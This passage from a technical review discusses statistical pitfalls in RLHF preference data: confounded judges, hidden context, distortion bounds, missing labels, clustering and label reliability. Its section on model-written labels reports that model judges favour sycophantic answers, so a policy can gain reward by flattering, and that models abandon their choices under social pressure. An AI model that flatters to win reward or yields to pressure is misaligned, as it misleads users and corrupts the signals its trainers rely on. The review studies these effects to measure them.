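As an invented example, suppose experts are 10 per cent of the population but write 90 per cent of the specialist prompts. Given a technical answer and a plain one, experts prefer the technical answer 80 per cent of the time and everyone else 30 per cent. The technical answer then wins 75 per cent of the logged comparisons on these prompts, while a random member of the population would choose it 35 per cent of the time. The bias is the difference in the share of experts multiplied by the difference in their preferences, $(0.9-0.1)\times(0.8-0.3)=0.4$. A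 preference model that predicts 75 per cent has residuals that average zero, so the correction leaves its estimate unchanged.

Yet 75 per cent is the right target for some deployments. If the same people will keep asking the same questions and reading the answers themselves, a developer should want the preferences of those who ask, and 90 per cent of them are experts. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public comparison site, where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. These votes are reasonable evidence of what such visitors like on the questions they bring, but weaker evidence of what other readers would like, for example patients reading answers to prompts that a hospital has written for them. Termignon and colleagues call the site's ranking indicative because visitors select themselves.

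When the deployment differs from the log, the simplest test is to have randomly chosen judges label a random sample of the logged pairs. In the example, the new labels would differ from the logged ones by 40 percentage points, and a hundred pairs would be enough to detect this. However, random assignment changes the question, because it also measures preferences that may not be worth much, such as a layperson's preference between two answers about drug interactions.

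If the log records who is an expert, the analyst can reweight instead. Each expert's label on a specialist prompt gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 and each layperson's a weight of 0.9/0.1, which brings the average back to 35 per cent. The result relies heavily on the few laypeople who asked such questions, so 1,000 labels give only about as much precision as 123 equally weighted ones. If the trait was never recorded, the analyst can still calculate how strong its effect would have to be to erase the estimated preference. An estimated total preference of 0.56 falls to 0.50 if the trait is 20 percentage points more common among the log's judges than in the target population and shifts preferences by 30 percentage points. No calculation on the log can settle whether that is plausible, so the analyst has to rely on their own judgement about the people who labelled the pairs.

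### A test with helpfulness and harmlessness

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a version of this problem on the Helpful and Harmless data. Its annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a very different set for harmlessness, so the objective always matched the type of prompt. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels that score each set by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the objective matched the prompt type from 50 per cent (no confounding) to 100 per cent.

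They trained three reward models, each with the objective as an input. The basic model added the objective to the text's features. The two-headed model learned one representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model also penalised representations from which a second network could predict the objective. The table shows accuracy on new pairs where the objective did not match the prompt type.

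| Matched in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matched pairs, accuracy stayed between 61 and 68 per cent and rose slightly as confounding increased, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen no problem. The adversarial model did better than the basic model when the data included some mismatched pairs, and slightly worse when it included none. Collecting a tenth of the data under the "wrong" pairing helped more than any change of architecture did at 100 per cent confounding.

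The experiment is about a recorded trait with poor overlap. All three models were given each judge's objective, and the mismatched labels did not come from people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real logs seldom contain the objective, and they suggest asking judges for reasons, inferring their aims from demographics or past conversations, and generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature.

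### Judges who want different things

Random assignment removes confounding but leaves disagreement, which can reverse a ranking by average reward, as the response-time example showed. Suppose 60 per cent of judges favour response A by 3 units of reward and 40 per cent favour B by 6, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. A's share of comparisons is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3)+0.4\,\sigma(-6)=0.573,$$

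but B's average reward is higher by $0.4\times6-0.6\times3=0.6$. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels puts A ahead by 0.29. The minority's stronger feelings hardly register, because someone who favours B by 6 already picks it 99.8 per cent of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's inputs. They prove that when developers compare all pairs of responses equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance of beating another response. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. In their example where the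 rankings disagree, a college advice chatbot learns to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else.

Total preference is a Borda count in which the opposing responses come from the reference policy. The doubly robust estimate of 57 per cent is therefore correct as a statement about choices, and is wrong only if someone interprets it as average benefit.

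Borda counts also depend on which responses people compared. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. For 306 of those questions, changing how often each option appeared as an opponent could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

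Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit this can cost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and let a number $\beta$ set how reliably choices follow utility. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy a method learns, in the worst case over populations. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

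$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The judges of A and B fit this framework with $\beta=6$ if the majority's utilities are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's are 0 for A and 1 for B. Average utility is then 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. The ratio is 1.33, compared with a worst case of 3.01 for $\beta=6$. This ratio depends on where the zero point of utility is set, which can't be determined from comparisons. Adding a positive constant to every utility would bring the ratio closer to 1.

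Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, achieves this bound. For reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, and for DPO, the distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially once a KL limit applies. Nash learning limits how bad the outcome can get, but it would still choose A here because A beats the only alternative.

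### What linked labels and recorded groups add

Anonymous labels cannot distinguish the divided population from one in which everyone mildly prefers A, by 0.29. A second label from the same judge can. If the developer shows each person the pair twice, and the two choices are independent given that person's rewards, judges in the divided population make the same choice both times in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for judges with the mild preference.

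Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO. They estimate how much rewards vary between people, then add a term for that variance to the predicted choice probability. In the 60/40 example, the correction correctly puts B ahead, but by about 1.3, which is twice the true difference. If the minority favoured B by 4 instead of 6, A would have the higher average reward by 0.2, but the correction would still put B ahead by about the same amount because the two populations produce nearly the same labels. The correction is therefore safer where people differ mildly.

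Shirali and colleagues also construct a loss that recovers the average reward exactly, provided a member of every type of user labels every pair. The loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that with more than three types no loss of this kind can use the others. A panel of three people from the majority and two from the minority would be unanimous about once in 9,000 attempts. B would win 95 per cent of those unanimous votes, so the method would reach the right answer, but it would discard nearly all the labels. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

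If the developer also knows each user's group at deployment, it can give A to the first group and B to the second, which raises average utility in the example from 0.4 to 0.7. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use one comparison per user to learn a single policy that depends on recorded and possibly overlapping group memberships. As data accumulates, the policy matches the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose. In comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, its worst-group distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If the groups are unrelated to taste, there is no such gain, and the worst-case bound is the best possible guarantee.

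Siththaranjan and colleagues use no recorded groups and fit a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined, and this drop is a correct sign of hidden context. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each response by a low quantile of its fitted distribution reduced this to 13 per cent. The method's estimate of disagreement depends partly on the assumption that the rewards of two responses are drawn independently, which would be false for the judges of A and B.

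### Skipped and tied pairs

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between two kinds of human judgement. Like the leaderboard method described earlier, it assumes that, given the recorded texts, whether a label is missing does not depend on what the label would have been. This holds if a developer skips long answers to save money, but it may fail if a judge skips a pair because both answers are bad or because the better one is offensive.

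The average of voluntary feedback can be far from the true satisfaction rate. If 80 per cent of answers satisfy users but dissatisfied users respond ten times as often, only 29 per cent of the feedback is positive. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of this sort and found that the plain average missed the true rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their model came within 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough outside knowledge of response rates. Without that knowledge, every version missed by 22 to 33 points, because the same feedback could come from many dissatisfied users or from a few who respond more often.

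For skipped pairs, an analyst can at least calculate bounds. Suppose judges labelled 70 per cent of pairs and preferred the new policy in 60 per cent of those. The new policy's win rate over all pairs then lies between 0.42, if it would have lost every skipped pair, and 0.72, if it would have won them all. More data of the same kind does not narrow this range. The new policy loses its overall lead only if it would win fewer than 27 per cent of the skipped pairs. This threshold is often more useful than the bounds because people can debate whether the win rate on skipped pairs is that low. The developer can also estimate that rate by paying other judges to label 400 skipped pairs chosen at random. The estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, which adds less than one point of uncertainty to the overall win rate.

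Researchers need a rule for ties before they collect data. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a small study of conversations with an AI assistant, annotators marked 39 of 96 comparisons as ties. With that share of ties, a policy that wins 60 per cent of the decided comparisons has a total preference of 56 per cent if a tie counts as half a win. Forcing annotators to choose gives a similar figure if they break ties at random, but not if they pick the longer answer. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* keeps ties as a separate category, which preserves the information and lets researchers decide later how to count them.

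### Repeated judges and repeated prompts

One judge usually labels many pairs, and one prompt may appear in many records. If a judge's labels share a tendency, the hundredth label from that judge adds less information than the first. With $m$ records per judge and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two records from the same judge, the variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the records were independent. Suppose 50 judges each label 200 pairs, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\rho=0.05$. The usual standard error for the 10,000 comparisons is 0.005, but the correct one is 0.017, about what 900 independent records would give.

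The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each judge before squaring:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{i\in j}\big(\psi_i-\hat p\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $j$ runs over judges and $i$ over the records of judge $j$. When prompts repeat too, an analyst can add the variance clustered by judge to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtract the variance clustered by judge-prompt combination. These variance estimates work poorly when there are few judges. Cross-fitting also has to keep the records in each of these groups together. If a judge's records fall on both sides of the split, the preference model can learn that judge's habits, and the residuals will be smaller than they should be.

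Wu's study of human judges shows the effect on a small scale. Wu secretly swapped the participant's choice in 200 trials, four for each of 50 participants, and participants noticed 18 of the swaps. Treating the trials as independent gives the detection rate a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. But all 18 detections came from 11 participants, and clustering by participant raises the standard error to between 2.5 and 3.1 points, depending on how the detections were spread among those 11.

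Clustering by judge does not help if all the judges share a tendency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change what annotators reward, and that people on the same shifts would change together. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no measurements yet. They rightly distinguish two consequences. Correlation between judges reduces the effective number of records, while a lasting shift in one direction biases the average even if the judges are independent. Testing for either requires the log to record who labelled each pair and when. The French site requires no accounts and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so its analysts cannot link a visitor's votes over time.

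### How often judges agree

Published agreement rates vary with the task. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, people choosing between two models' answers agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56 per cent of the time. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in the Helpful and Harmless data 56 per cent of the time. When Anthropic collected that data, researchers and annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time.

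Judges can disagree often even when nothing has gone wrong. If, for every pair, 75 per cent of judges prefer the same response, two randomly chosen judges agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and total preference is still well defined. It is more informative to compare how often different judges agree with how often the same judge makes the same choice on two occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent of the time where their first preference had been slight. If different judges on the same pairs also agreed about 68 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement would be noise within each person. If they agreed much less often, it would reflect lasting differences in taste. None of these studies reports both rates for the same pairs, but a developer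 could measure them on a few hundred comparisons.

### Labels written by models

A developer who replaces human labellers with a language model gets consistent labels cheaply. In *TaP*, different models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, more often than people did. This agreement is a reason for caution as well as an advantage, because models that make the same mistakes provide little independent evidence, and ten of them may provide only slightly more than one.

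Model judges' shared mistakes can also favour particular policies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that model judges preferred sycophantic responses about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people were split about evenly. On such pairs, a policy that learns to flatter would gain about 30 percentage points with model judges and nothing with people. Models' verdicts can also depend on the conversation. When Wu put social pressure on models to abandon a choice they had just made, the median model did so in 91 per cent of trials.

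If all the labels come from models, every estimator in the preceding sections still works, but it estimates the total preference among model judges. To estimate what people prefer, the analyst needs human labels on a random subset of pairs and can use the model's labels as predictions of them, as in the earlier leaderboard method. The residuals measure how far the model's labels differ from people's.

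### Whether choices measure what people value

A developer can meet all four conditions and still know only what people chose. The claim that a log supports accurate choice probabilities is statistical, and the developer can test most of it. But the estimators in this literature neither assume nor establish that those probabilities measure what people value, which is a psychological claim.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't reflect a settled preference. They draw on survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When one person rated two very similar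 exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36 per cent, although the paired prompts were less alike.

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms. The majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. They read this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering would change whose standards count instead of removing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

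They recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others, randomising the order and asking several questions about the same value. These checks need only a small part of the labelling budget, but they miss people who consistently apply a different standard, such as taking "helpful" to mean "reassuring".

Asking judges to explain their choices, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose, may help less than it appears to. In Wu's swapped trials, participants had to justify their choice while looking at the response they had rejected, and some praised details found only in that response. This shows that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, but not that the original labels were wrong, since the swap came after the choice.

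Auditing labels against a stated standard is more direct. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flagged 100 labels in the Helpful and Harmless data that seemed to favor longer responses. In a blind second reading for helpfulness, annotators judged 47 of these labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Some of the annotators had also written the paper, and the second reading is still a human choice. A developer can instead compare the labels with a later outcome where one exists, such as whether the code ran or whether the student could solve the next problem alone.
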